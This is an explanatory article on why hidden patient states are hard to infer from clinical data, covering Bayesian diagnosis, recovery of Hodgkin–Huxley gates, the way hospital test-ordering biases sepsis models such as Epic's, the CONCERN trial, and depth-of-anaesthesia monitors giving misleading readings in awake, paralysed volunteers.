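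*The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* describes physiological measurements as an unsatisfactory guide to the degree of bleeding. It recommends combining them with the pattern of injury, how the injury happened and how the patient responds to initial treatment.

### One low pressure and three diagnoses

Zenker and colleagues worked out what a program should infer when several explanations fit the data. They simulated a circulation with a baroreflex and gave their program a single, extremely low arterial pressure reading of 25 mmHg. At first, virtual patients could differ only in blood volume and heart strength. The program calculated a posterior probability distribution over all combinations of the two instead of searching for the best fit.

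The posterior formed a long ridge of combinations that would all produce such a reading. When the typical measurement error was 10 mmHg, the ridge had two peaks. One corresponded to heart failure, with a weak heart and a normal or high blood volume, and the other to hypovolaemia, with a normal heart and a low blood volume. A program that reported only the best fit would have left out one of these explanations.

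The researchers then simulated giving the patient 1,500 ml of fluid. The posterior moved towards heart failure if the pressure rose only to 30 mmHg, and towards hypovolaemia if it rose to 70 mmHg. With a measurement error of 30 mmHg, the test was less decisive, and a poor response to fluid no longer ruled out hypovolaemia.

The fluid test separated two causes, but it was less conclusive once the program allowed for a third by letting the vessels' resistance vary. A poor response could then also mean that the vessels had lost their tone, as they can in severe infection. A rise to 50 mmHg left an even more complicated set of explanations.

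The result also depended on the prior, the probabilities the program started with before using any data. With the imprecise reading, the heart-failure peak nearly disappeared under a prior that favoured typical patients, but remained under one that treated all values within a range as equally likely. With the first prior, a program could give hypovolaemia a high probability mainly because heart failure is less common.

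These patients were simulated, and the program used the same equations that had generated their readings. A real patient's circulation would match those equations less well. Still, Zenker and colleagues argue persuasively that the ambiguity has clinical meaning. A posterior with several peaks is a numerical version of the list of possible diagnoses that doctors keep and revise as results come in.

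### When a steady reading hides the driver

In the pressure example, the two unknowns were multiplied together. A hidden driver can also be mixed up with the patient's own dynamics, even when a sensor records the state perfectly. Take a simple version of the state equation:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u

Let x be the amount of a drug in the blood, a the fraction that remains after an hour, and u the amount that enters the blood each hour. Suppose x stays at 10. The body may be clearing the drug slowly while a little enters, with a = 0.9 and u = 1, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Or it may be clearing it quickly while a lot enters, with a = 0.5 and u = 5, since 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. Any value of a fits the readings if u = 10 × (1 − a), so further steady readings after the first two don't help tell these explanations apart.

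The difference matters when something changes. For example, if the drug stops entering, x will be 9 an hour later in the first case and 5 in the second. To find out which case is true before that happens, someone has to intervene, as with Gilpin's equivalent drivers, by moving x away from 10. If a nurse injects 2 more units, x becomes 12, and an hour later it will be 11.8 in the first case and 11 in the second.

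With a noisy sensor, a gap of 0.8 may be too small to see. The gap is always 0.4 times the size of the injection, so 10 units would give 19 or 15. That difference is much clearer, but an injection that large might not be safe. Repeating the small injection and averaging the results would also help.

The injection also can tell the explanations apart only if u stays the same. A reading of 11 after the injection fits a = 0.5 and u = 5, but it also fits a = 0.9 if u fell from 1 to 0.2 during that hour. If the hidden driver can take any value at any time, the model can fit every response, so developers have to limit how quickly the driver may change.

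### Good reconstruction as evidence for the hidden cause

Developers often show that their model closely reproduces the observed signals, but this does not establish that its hidden variables are about right. In the examples above, bleeding and vasodilation both reproduced the 51 mmHg exactly. A poor fit is a reason to reject or improve a model, but when two models both fit well, the fit can't be used to choose between them.

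Predicting new data is a harder test because the model has not been fitted to those readings. But if the new data come from the same conditions, the test may still not distinguish between competing explanations. Both versions of the drug model correctly predict that x will still be 10 tomorrow.

A real recording varies more than a flat line, so the models that fit it might all have nearly the same hidden variables. Testing this requires a system whose hidden variables and equations are known, and nerve cells are a good example.

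### Recovering the hidden gates of a nerve cell

In the late 1940s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley were studying the electrical pulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre. They could control the voltage across the membrane and measure the current, but they could not see what let the current through. They proposed three hidden variables, n, m and h, which act like gates. Each gate moves towards a target that depends on the voltage:

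rate of change of gate = (target − present value) / τ

Here τ is a time constant, so a gate with a small τ moves quickly. The resulting equations reproduced the currents and the nerve's pulses.

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) asked whether machine learning could find these gates from current and voltage alone. They simulated 2,600 recordings with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and used 2,080 of them for training. In some recordings, they injected a current and recorded the voltage, while in others they set the voltage and recorded the current. They used eight kinds of stimulus in all, including steps, frequency sweeps and random switching.

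The main model was given 15 milliseconds of a recording and the upcoming stimulus, and predicted the next 20 milliseconds of the response. It had between one and six hidden numbers. Zang and colleagues built in some general physics, such as hidden numbers that relax towards a voltage-dependent target, but did not specify how many gates there were or how they behaved. They also did not use the true gate values in training or in any decision about which model to keep.

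They did not open the file of true values until this point. They then fitted a decoder, a formula that converts the model's hidden numbers and the voltage into estimates of n, m and h. They tested it first on recordings with kinds of stimulus used in training, then on four kinds that were not. Finally, they used the decoder to convert the model's internal dynamics into the gates' units and compared the result with the true equations.

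An R² of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means an estimate no better than always giving the average, and a negative value means a worse one. With three hidden numbers, as many as there were gates, the decoder recovered the gates with an R² of about 0.995 for familiar stimuli but 0.378 for unfamiliar ones. Adding more hidden numbers helped a good deal, although most of the variation in them still lay along three directions.

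The results were worse when compared with the true equations. The table shows the main model's average results. The last two columns are for the fast gate, m, at the same 39,616 moments in recordings where the experimenter set the voltage.

| Hidden numbers | R² for all gates, unfamiliar stimuli | R² for the value of m | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
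| 5 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.841 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The model could estimate the value of m almost exactly while being badly wrong about how m was changing. One reason is that m follows the voltage so closely that the voltage alone predicted it with an R² of 0.976. The model's hidden numbers did add information, but most of the high score came from the voltage, which the experimenter had set.

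In the recordings with injected current, the decoder relied on the voltage even more. It recovered m with an R² of 0.894 when given three hidden numbers and the recorded voltage, and 0.410 when Zang and colleagues replaced the recorded voltage with the model's own prediction.

The other reason is that, in the gate equation, an error in a gate's value produces an error in its rate of change equal to the value error divided by τ. If the value is off by 0.02, the rate is off by 0.004 per millisecond when τ is 5 milliseconds, but by 0.2 per millisecond when τ is 0.1 milliseconds. An error from the model's own dynamics can add to this or partly cancel it. Two models with the same score for the gate's value can therefore have very different errors in its dynamics.

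Zang and colleagues tested whether their comparison method caused the problem. When they applied it to hidden numbers built directly from the true gates, the R² for the rate of change of m was 0.995 for one version and 0.970 for another. The problem also appeared in S4D, a sequence model that was the best predictor and recovered the gates from unfamiliar stimuli with an R² of 0.916. S4D decoded m with an R² of 0.993, but its R² for the rate of change of m was only 0.406.

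With three hidden numbers, the main model produced the right number of nerve pulses in only about a third of the test windows. Better predictors may well get closer to the true dynamics. But the study shows that an accurate hidden value is not enough to establish the dynamics, even in a clean simulation of a single type of cell, where recovery should be easier than in a patient. Treatment often depends on the dynamics. For example, a doctor who knows a patient's blood volume still needs to know how it will change when the fluid stops.

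### Telling internal dynamics from outside input

Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of a method that looks for compact equations, one that received the experimenter's commands as an input and one that did not. With three hidden numbers, both versions recovered the gates from unfamiliar stimuli about equally well, with R² values of 0.735 and 0.740. But when the experimenter set the voltage, the version without the commands scored −0.124 on how its hidden numbers changed, compared with 0.628 for the version with them.

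In the drug example, a model that leaves out an input can fit the data better with the wrong dynamics. Suppose the true values are a = 0.5 and u = 5, but the model has no term for u. With a = 0.5, it predicts that the level will fall from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5. With a = 1, it correctly predicts that the level will stay at 10, because the higher value of a makes up for the missing input.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, found the same effect in a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuit connections are all known. The simulated fish swims in response to moving stripes, as real larvae do. The task was to predict the activity of 36 neural units over the next 256 milliseconds. When the researchers gave the true circuit its past activity but set the visual input to zero, it predicted worse than a simple baseline that carried forward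 the average past activity. The true circuit settles to rest without visual input, but the activity it had to predict continued because the stripes kept moving. When they restored the visual input, the true circuit's error fell to the limit of the computer's precision.

Having the input was still not enough to find the right circuit. Lueckmann and colleagues used a language model to write and improve hundreds of candidate programs, and kept those that predicted best on three patterns of moving stripes. The best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a fourth, new pattern. It had largely missed the connections that carry visual information to one group of neurons. Instead, it connected those neurons to each other and used memory in place of visual input.

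The researchers then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed, but not how strong they were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from this search did much better on the fourth pattern. It also had the right signs and relative strengths for the connections to that group of neurons, and its overall connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller.

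Intensive care software has a similar problem with inputs. An infusion pump can record a drug's dose, but pain, an infection or a slow bleed may go unrecorded. A model without these inputs may attribute their effects to the patient's heart or vessels. The zebrafish researchers also had noise-free observations of every neuron and an exact wiring diagram, neither of which is available for a patient.

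### Constraints, extra sensors and known interventions

Ambiguity depends on how much the model and the data leave open, and developers can change both. In the zebrafish study, the wiring diagram ruled out the false solutions without any measurements of connection strength. Physiology provides similar constraints, such as the shared nerve activity that helps iCVS to fit its 15 parameters.

A constraint can also produce a single answer that is wrong. If a developer fixes the resistance at 17 in the first example, a pressure difference of 51 mmHg can only mean an output of 3 litres. This makes the output identifiable, but every patient with vasodilation will appear to have a low output. Agreement between repeated fits would not reveal the mistake, because every fit would make the same assumption.

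An extra sensor is safer if it measures something that the existing signals don't determine. If thermodilution shows that the output is still 5 litres, the resistance must be 10.2. In *Breaking Rank*, Thornton, Halliday and colleagues (2026) used a simulated circulation with ten parameters to test how much different signals help. They generated 50 virtual patients, many with conditions such as heart failure or high blood pressure, and tried to recover each patient's parameters from different combinations of four signals: the pressures in the arteries, the veins and the heart's main pumping chamber, and the volume of that chamber.

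With pressures alone, even the improved method of Thornton and colleagues could not reliably estimate parameters more accurately than the initial guess, except for those that describe the timing of the heartbeat. Given arterial pressure, venous pressure and chamber volume with 1% noise, it usually recovered almost all the parameters to within 5%. Thornton and colleagues explain that in this model, nobody can derive resistance or compliance without some measure of flow, which the change in volume provides. Adding more pressure sensors does not provide it. This is a reason to be cautious about iCVS, which starts from two pressure traces, although it adds constraints from reflexes and age that this test did not include.

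Thornton and colleagues generated their data from the same model they fitted, so the result is a best case. They also had a continuous record of the chamber's volume, whereas a ward would normally have only an occasional ultrasound scan. Even a scan can help a great deal, though. *The rise of point-of-care ultrasound in cardiopulmonary diagnostics* cites a meta-analysis in which bedside ultrasound identified the mechanism of shock with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. *Heart in Distress* describes the usual reasoning. The doctor first estimates the cardiac index, because a low value makes vasodilation less likely. If the index is low, a large vein that collapses easily suggests low blood volume, and a poorly contracting heart suggests heart failure.

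The third remedy is a known intervention, such as the injection in the drug example or the fluid in Zenker's simulation. Doctors already use the response to fluid this way. An intervention separates causes only to the extent that they predict different responses. For example, a good response to fluid suggests low blood volume but doesn't show where the volume went.

Not every parameter has to be identifiable. Preston and colleagues point out that data can determine a particular combination of parameters even when each one remains uncertain, and that a model with uncertain parameters may still predict well under the conditions in which it was fitted. For iCVS, the data might show whether I_ex is negative while leaving many of the other parameters uncertain. The point about prediction is less reassuring at the bedside, because treatment changes the conditions. A parameter that hardly mattered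 while the patient was stable can become critical once a drug is given.

Developers can use profile likelihood to check whether the data identify a particular quantity. They fix the quantity at one value, refit everything else, record how good the fit is, and repeat for other values. In the pressure example, fixing the output at 3, 4 or 5 litres gives resistances of 17, 12.75 and 10.2, and the fit is perfect every time, so the data do not identify the output. For iCVS, a developer could fix I_ex at zero and refit the other parameters. If the fit barely got worse, the recording would be compatible with no fluid loss.

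Preston and colleagues also recommend simulating data from known parameters and checking whether the program can recover them. A program that fails this test is unlikely to do better with a real patient. Passing does not rule out failure with a real patient, because the simulated data obey the model's equations exactly.

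## When the inferred variable reflects hospital practice instead of the patient

In the examples so far, the sensors kept recording regardless of what anybody thought about the patient. Many entries in a hospital record exist only because somebody made a decision, such as when a doctor ordered a blood test or a nurse took an extra set of vital signs. The care process consists of staff and institutional decisions about what to measure, record and treat, and when. A program that looks for a hidden cause behind the record may find the care process instead of the illness. The number it reports as "severity" would then partly reflect how worried the staff were or what the local protocol required.

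### One lactate test, from order to model input

Lactate tends to build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors often measure it when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient has become slightly confused and tells a doctor, who orders a lactate test. The result is 4.2 millimoles per litre, which is high. The patient in the next bed seems well, so nobody orders the test and that patient's record contains no lactate result.

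Most models need a number in every field. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn et al., 2026) describes the usual solution for missing results, a placeholder that no real result could equal, such as −1. In its example, two patients have results of 4.2 and 1.1 and two have no test, so the model receives 4.2, 1.1, −1 and −1. These four numbers also show which patients the doctors chose to test.

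A simple model might add 0.5 points to a risk score for each unit of lactate. The four patients would then get 2.1, 0.55, −0.5 and −0.5 points, so the untested patients would score lower than the patient whose lactate was measured and normal. A more flexible model can treat −1 as a separate category and learn that patients in it usually do well. That may be true, but it reflects the doctors' judgement about whom to test. The autoencoders described earlier have the same problem because they also have to rebuild the placeholders, so one of their hidden numbers may come to represent whether anyone ordered the test.

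Replacing −1 with the average result doesn't solve this, because untested patients are still identifiable by their shared value. Shahin and colleagues prove that filled-in values carry no information about whether a test was ordered only if they have the same distribution as the measured values. A developer could match the distributions by drawing the filled-in values at random from tested patients' results, but the model would then treat patients nobody was worried about as if they had lactate levels typical of patients who caused concern.

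### What an order predicts without its result

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well doctors' decisions to order tests predict survival. They used the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year, and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the mere presence of a test in the record was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

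The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind). The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing predicted better than the result for 118 of those.

The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, is an example. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Staff rarely draw blood at night from patients who seem well, so being tested at 4 am was a worse sign than having an abnormal result at 4 pm.

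Agniel and colleagues kept their models deliberately crude, and timing would presumably add less to a model that also included the patient's diagnoses and drugs. Some blood values also follow a daily rhythm, so part of the effect of timing may be biological. The researchers argue that modeling the pattern explicitly, rather than discarding it as noise, can improve predictions, though they warn that such a model might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied the data.

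Even there, a change in hospital policy could make the inferred variable unreliable. If a hospital started measuring lactate in every new patient, a model trained on the old records would give all of them the higher risk previously associated with a lactate order, even though they were no sicker than earlier patients.

### Sepsis predictions before anyone suspects sepsis

The Epic sepsis model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used in American hospitals. Every 20 minutes it uses the patient's record, including any antibiotics, to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

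The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then tried earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, because such an order suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

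| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so an alert that was right 5% of the time gave staff almost no information.

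Losing the clinicians' suspicion can explain only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, presumably because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when the signs are fainter. On this rough comparison, earlier timing explains more than half of the Epic model's drop, and that model's dependence on clinicians' actions may explain the rest. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered both models' AUCs, since patients without sepsis usually had more time to reach a high score.

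The results for single orders fit the idea that the model relied on doctors' suspicion of infection. Stopping at the first order for fluids left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.61, while stopping at the first blood culture reduced it to 0.53. Doctors give fluids for many reasons, but they often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect an infection.

An Epic spokesperson responded in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. This is possible, since an alert could prompt a team to act on a suspicion it already has. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

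The usual checks for data leakage would not detect this problem. Leakage generally means that a model used information that was not yet available, such as tomorrow's test result, whereas a lactate order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore recommends separately testing the model on data from before staff appear to have recognised the illness, and repeating the test with different signs of recognition. Removing orders from the inputs may not be enough if the outcome also depends on them. For example, Stanculescu and colleagues labelled babies as having sepsis based on a positive blood test, which requires somebody to have sent blood for testing.

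### Redundant alerts and false reassurance

If a doctor has already ordered a lactate test and antibiotics, a high score an hour later adds little except another alert. Staff who see many such alerts may start to ignore them.

A low score can be more dangerous. Suppose a patient is developing sepsis on a busy night and nobody has noticed. The record contains no lactate, no blood culture and few extra observations, so it resembles the record of a patient who is well. The score stays low partly because nobody has looked, and a nurse who trusts it may check on somebody else first. In the Michigan study, the model gave no alert before the first order in 80% of the sepsis cases, and Kamran and colleagues warn that these patients might go without timely monitoring if clinicians followed the model.

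### Why comparing hospitals does not settle the matter

Shahin and colleagues examined two ways of analyzing the records to separate the patient's biology from the care process, and proved that neither works without further assumptions.

The argument starts from a causal diagram. One arrow runs from the hospital to the patient's true physiology, because hospitals treat different mixes of patients. Another runs from the hospital to the intention to order a test, because practice varies. A third runs from physiology to that intention, because doctors worry more about sicker patients. A result exists if somebody intends to order the test and the patient doesn't die or leave first. A program then condenses the whole record into a summary, such as a risk flag, which reflects both physiology and practice.

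The diagram also has an arrow from physiology to the outcome, such as death within 30 days. It has no direct arrow from the hospital to the outcome. This reflects the hypothesis of "biological invariance", that patients in the same true state face the same risk at every hospital.

The first theorem concerns attempts to use a single dataset to separate the information a lactate value gives about the outcome from the information given by the decision to order the test. This requires knowing how lactate relates to the outcome among untested patients. If doctors test the patients whose lactate they expect to be high, the tested patients aren't representative of the others. In a small example, Shahin and colleagues filled in the untested patients' lactate values in two ways, both consistent with the recorded data. The value and the order together carried 0.247 bits of information about the outcome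 in one version and 0.556 in the other.

The second theorem has three assumptions: biological invariance holds, neither the order nor the summary affects the outcome directly, and patients with the same summary have the same mix of true states at each hospital. If all three are true, patients with the same summary must have the same outcome rate at every hospital. If the rates differ, at least one assumption is false, but the comparison doesn't reveal which one.

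According to the third theorem, whenever biology is shared but outcome rates differ, another model in which biology is not shared produces exactly the same data. Such records therefore cannot establish whether biology is shared.

Shahin and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals, here called A and B. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it. Software at both flags 90% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The only difference is that 30% of patients at A have sepsis, compared with 70% at B.

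| Per 100 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 27 | 63 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 7 | 3 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 23 | 51 |
| Death rate among flagged patients | 67.6% | 77.3% |

The gap is 9.6 percentage points, even though sepsis is equally deadly and the software equally accurate at both hospitals. It arises because a flagged patient at B is more likely to have sepsis.

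But the same figures would appear if the flag were always right and 67.6% of patients with sepsis died at A and 77.3% at B, with a similar gap among patients without sepsis. In that case, moving a patient with sepsis from A to B would raise their risk of death by 9.6 points, whereas under the first explanation it would make no difference. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but even a million would not be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

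An outside estimate of the flag's error rate would help show how large a gap shared biology could explain. If the flag were wrong for 5% of patients with sepsis and 5% of those without, shared biology could explain a gap of at most 7.5 points. It could explain a gap of 9.6 points only if the error rate were at least about 6.3%. Researchers could estimate the rate by comparing the flag with careful expert diagnoses.

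Agreement between hospitals doesn't establish shared biology, because differences in care and in patient mix could cancel out. Shahin and colleagues show that exact cancellation would be an unusual coincidence, so repeated agreement across many hospitals and tests is evidence for shared biology and the two conditions taken together. Partial cancellation could still leave a difference too small to detect. Testing a model at a second hospital is a good way to find out whether it predicts well there, but it can't show that the model has captured physiology, since doctors at both hospitals may order tests for the same reasons.

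### When every patient gets the test

Some tests involve almost no selection. Hospitals take a complete blood count from nearly every inpatient, so its presence reveals little about what staff were thinking. Continuous monitoring also involves little selection once it has started, but staff still have to decide who gets it. The iCVS software needs arterial and venous catheters, so it can only run on patients whom staff considered ill enough to need them.

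Routine testing removes the effect of how clinicians order tests, but not the difference in patient mix that caused the 9.6-point gap. Shahin and colleagues prove that, in two situations, routine testing can determine whether biology is shared.

In one case, the test captures everything about the patient's physiology that affects the outcome, and every hospital performs it the same way, so researchers can compare outcomes among patients with the same result. In the example, researchers with a perfect sepsis test would find that 30% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B had sepsis, and that sepsis was equally deadly at both. Few real tests come close to meeting these conditions.

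The other situation requires two imperfect yes-or-no tests on every patient. Each test must be equally accurate at both hospitals, and the proportion of sick patients must differ between the hospitals. Among patients with the same true state, the two test results must be unrelated to each other and to the outcome. There are six unknowns: the proportion of sick patients at each hospital, and for each test the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each hospital provides the proportions of patients with each of the four possible pairs of results. These add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary, and the two hospitals together provide six known values for the six unknowns. After solving for these, researchers can also work out the death rates for sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

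Repeating a test does not give independent errors if the same flaw affects both readings. The records alone can't confirm that the errors are independent, but laboratory staff may know enough about how the tests work to judge whether that is plausible.

These proofs concern a simplified model and use no patient data. The model also excludes cases where a test result leads to treatment that changes the outcome, as a high lactate often does. Hospitals could also change ordering practice deliberately, for example by introducing a new testing protocol on different wards at randomly chosen times. Like the known injection in the drug example, this would provide information that passive records lack.

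### CONCERN and the open use of nurses' judgement

Staff concern can also be a useful input when developers present it as concern. Nurses may notice that a patient has become paler, or that blood pressure recovers more slowly after they turn the patient over, and often respond by checking more frequently and writing more notes. Colleagues rarely view these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes how nurses can find it hard to justify their concern when the vital signs have not changed.

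The CONCERN early warning system looks for such patterns in nurses' records. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them only every six. Another nurse might withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is already about 60 instead of the usual 90. Every hour, the system turns the past day's records into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. They can click the icon to see which factors determined its color.

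In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals either to show the CONCERN score or to continue with usual care. Death was the first adverse event in 181 of 33,024 hospital stays (0.55%) in the CONCERN group and 265 of 27,869 (0.95%) in the usual-care group, a difference that NEJM Journal Watch puts at one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), so the risk of death at any given time was about a third lower in the CONCERN group.

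Average stays were also shorter, at 6.6 days instead of 7.2, and sepsis was slightly less common. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more frequent, which could mean doctors acted sooner on nurses' concerns. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

Parts of the analysis may have exaggerated the effect on deaths. It followed each patient only to the first event, so it did not count deaths after an unplanned transfer, and the CONCERN group had more transfers. By the raw counts, this group had about 58 more transfers and about 133 fewer deaths than it would have had at the usual-care rates, so the extra transfers alone could not explain the difference in deaths. The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any event. If a red icon prompted more conversations about such orders, this exclusion would have removed some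 dying patients from the CONCERN group's count.

Still, this is much stronger evidence of benefit than an AUC, and it shows that a program based on staff behaviour can help patients. A sepsis alert that follows a doctor's order mostly repeats what the doctor already suspects, whereas CONCERN passes a nurse's concern to colleagues who may not know about it. The trial did not compare CONCERN with a score based on vital signs, so it can't show that nursing records are the better source.

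CONCERN may also miss patients whom no nurse has had time to watch closely, because a short-staffed ward produces fewer of the entries the model depends on. Nurses might also change how they document once they know a program uses their entries. Partly for this reason, the researchers had planned to update the model every three months. They used the same version throughout because an interim analysis at the first site found no need for updates. However, habits may take longer to change than the one year the trial lasted.

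## Depth-of-anaesthesia monitors tested on awake, paralysed volunteers

A drug can break the link between a proxy and a hidden state in minutes, whereas nurses' habits may take years to drift away from what a model learned. This can happen with depth-of-anaesthesia monitors, which use the brain's electrical activity to estimate how deeply unconscious a patient is. There is normally no direct measure of consciousness to check these estimates against. But in a few experiments, healthy volunteers let anaesthetists paralyse them while they were wide awake, so the researchers knew the volunteers were conscious when the monitor displayed its estimate.

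### How a forehead signal becomes a number

The anaesthetist sticks a strip of electrodes to the patient's forehead to record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the small voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. The monitor converts the EEG into an index between 0 (a flat EEG) and 100 (fully awake). The best-studied index is the bispectral index, or BIS, which anaesthetists usually keep between 40 and 60 during surgery. The Entropy and Conox monitors use similar scales.

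The manufacturer has never fully disclosed how BIS works, but *Advances in anesthesia technology are improving patient care, but many challenges remain* describes its three components. The most influential one during light anaesthesia is a ratio of fast to slower activity:

relative beta ratio = log (power from 30 to 47 Hz / power from 11 to 20 Hz)

Power is the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. The second component, which dominates at the depths of anaesthesia used for surgery, also compares frequency ranges up to 47 Hz. The third detects the flat stretches of EEG that appear in very deep anaesthesia. The developers derived the algorithm from the EEGs of volunteers who received increasing doses of an anaesthetic such as isoflurane or propofol.

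Forehead electrodes also pick up the electromyogram (EMG), the electrical activity of face and scalp muscles. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) note in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* that the EMG overlaps with the EEG above 30 Hz, which is where the frequency range in the ratio's numerator begins. Suppose an awake person's brain contributes 1 unit of power to this upper range and 10 units to the lower range, and the muscles add 9 units to the upper range. The ratio is 10/10 and its base-10 logarithm is 0. If a drug silences the muscles, the ratio falls to 1/10 and its logarithm to −1, although brain activity has not changed. A sedative that cut the upper range from 10 units to 1 would give the same result.

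Muscle activity is a reasonable proxy for wakefulness in most people, because the face relaxes as they lose consciousness and tenses as they wake. But surgical patients often receive a neuromuscular blocking drug, which stops nerves from activating the muscles so that the surgeon can work or a tube can pass into the windpipe. The drug does not make them unconscious or relieve pain. Once it takes effect, the muscle signal disappears whether or not the patient is awake.

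Experts disagree about whether the designers intended to use muscle activity as a proxy. Halder and colleagues write that BIS and Entropy explicitly include it. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an anaesthetist's essay, cites a 2023 reconstruction of the BIS algorithm that found no deliberate use of it. But according to the same reconstruction, the frequencies of muscle and brain signals overlap and paralysis may lower the index, so a paralysed patient could get a misleading number whether or not the designers intended to use muscle activity.

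### Low BIS readings in people who were awake

In 2003, Messner and two colleagues had themselves paralysed with suxamethonium, a short-acting blocking drug, without anaesthetic. Their BIS fell from 96 or 97 to lows between 9 and 64, then recovered as the drug wore off. They used an early version of the software, and *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* notes that they kept no record of the raw EEG, so nobody could check whether the brain signal itself had changed.

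Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 10 volunteers who worked in anaesthesia. They tested two versions of BIS that hospitals were using at the time, and two drugs, suxamethonium and the longer-acting rocuronium. Before giving the drug, they inflated a blood pressure cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of it, a method called the isolated forearm technique. The volunteers could still move that hand, so they could answer questions with hand signals and show that they were awake.

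The index fell to about 80 almost immediately, then dropped sharply several minutes later. The lowest values were 44 on one monitor and 47 on the other, both within the target range for surgery. Some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes, and the index did not return to its starting level until they could move again. A conventional 22-channel EEG recorded at the same time lost the traces of muscle activity and eye movements but did not otherwise change.

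*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the index fell to a median of 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium. Those values wrongly suggest that a person answering questions is sedated, but an alarm set to sound above 60 would have gone off at either one.

### Replaying the recordings to Entropy and Conox

Because the team had kept the EEGs, it could test other monitors without paralysing anyone again. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023) played the recordings into an Entropy monitor, which bases its indices on how irregular the signal is. State Entropy, the monitor's index of unconsciousness, fell below 60 in eight of nine rocuronium trials and nine of ten suxamethonium trials. The researchers also played each recording 30 times, and the monitor did not give exactly the same values each time,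 mainly because of a repeating cycle within the device.

In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025), the same three researchers did this with the Conox. Its qCON index is supposed to indicate the level of consciousness, and its qNOX index how likely the patient is to respond to a painful stimulus. During paralysis, qCON fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials and qNOX in 11 of 19. Of the qCON values during paralysis, 42% were below 60, so the monitor indicated anaesthesia much of the time.

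All three monitors failed, so the problem isn't limited to BIS. Manufacturers built the indices in different ways, but each one fell when the muscle signal disappeared. The recordings all came from the same small group, so the replays do not show how often the problem would occur in other people.

### Why the usual validation missed the fault

Researchers usually validate a measure of consciousness by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep or anaesthetised. These groups also differ in muscle activity, so a measure that responded only to muscle activity could pass the test. To tell whether a measure responds to consciousness or to muscle activity, researchers need to test people who are conscious but have no muscle activity.

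Halder and colleagues used EEG recordings from six volunteers, made between 2006 and 2008. Each volunteer was first awake and able to move, then awake and paralysed, and finally paralysed and sedated with propofol. They divided two minutes of EEG from each state into overlapping five-second segments. For each of several proposed measures of awareness, they trained a classifier on five people and tested it on the sixth.

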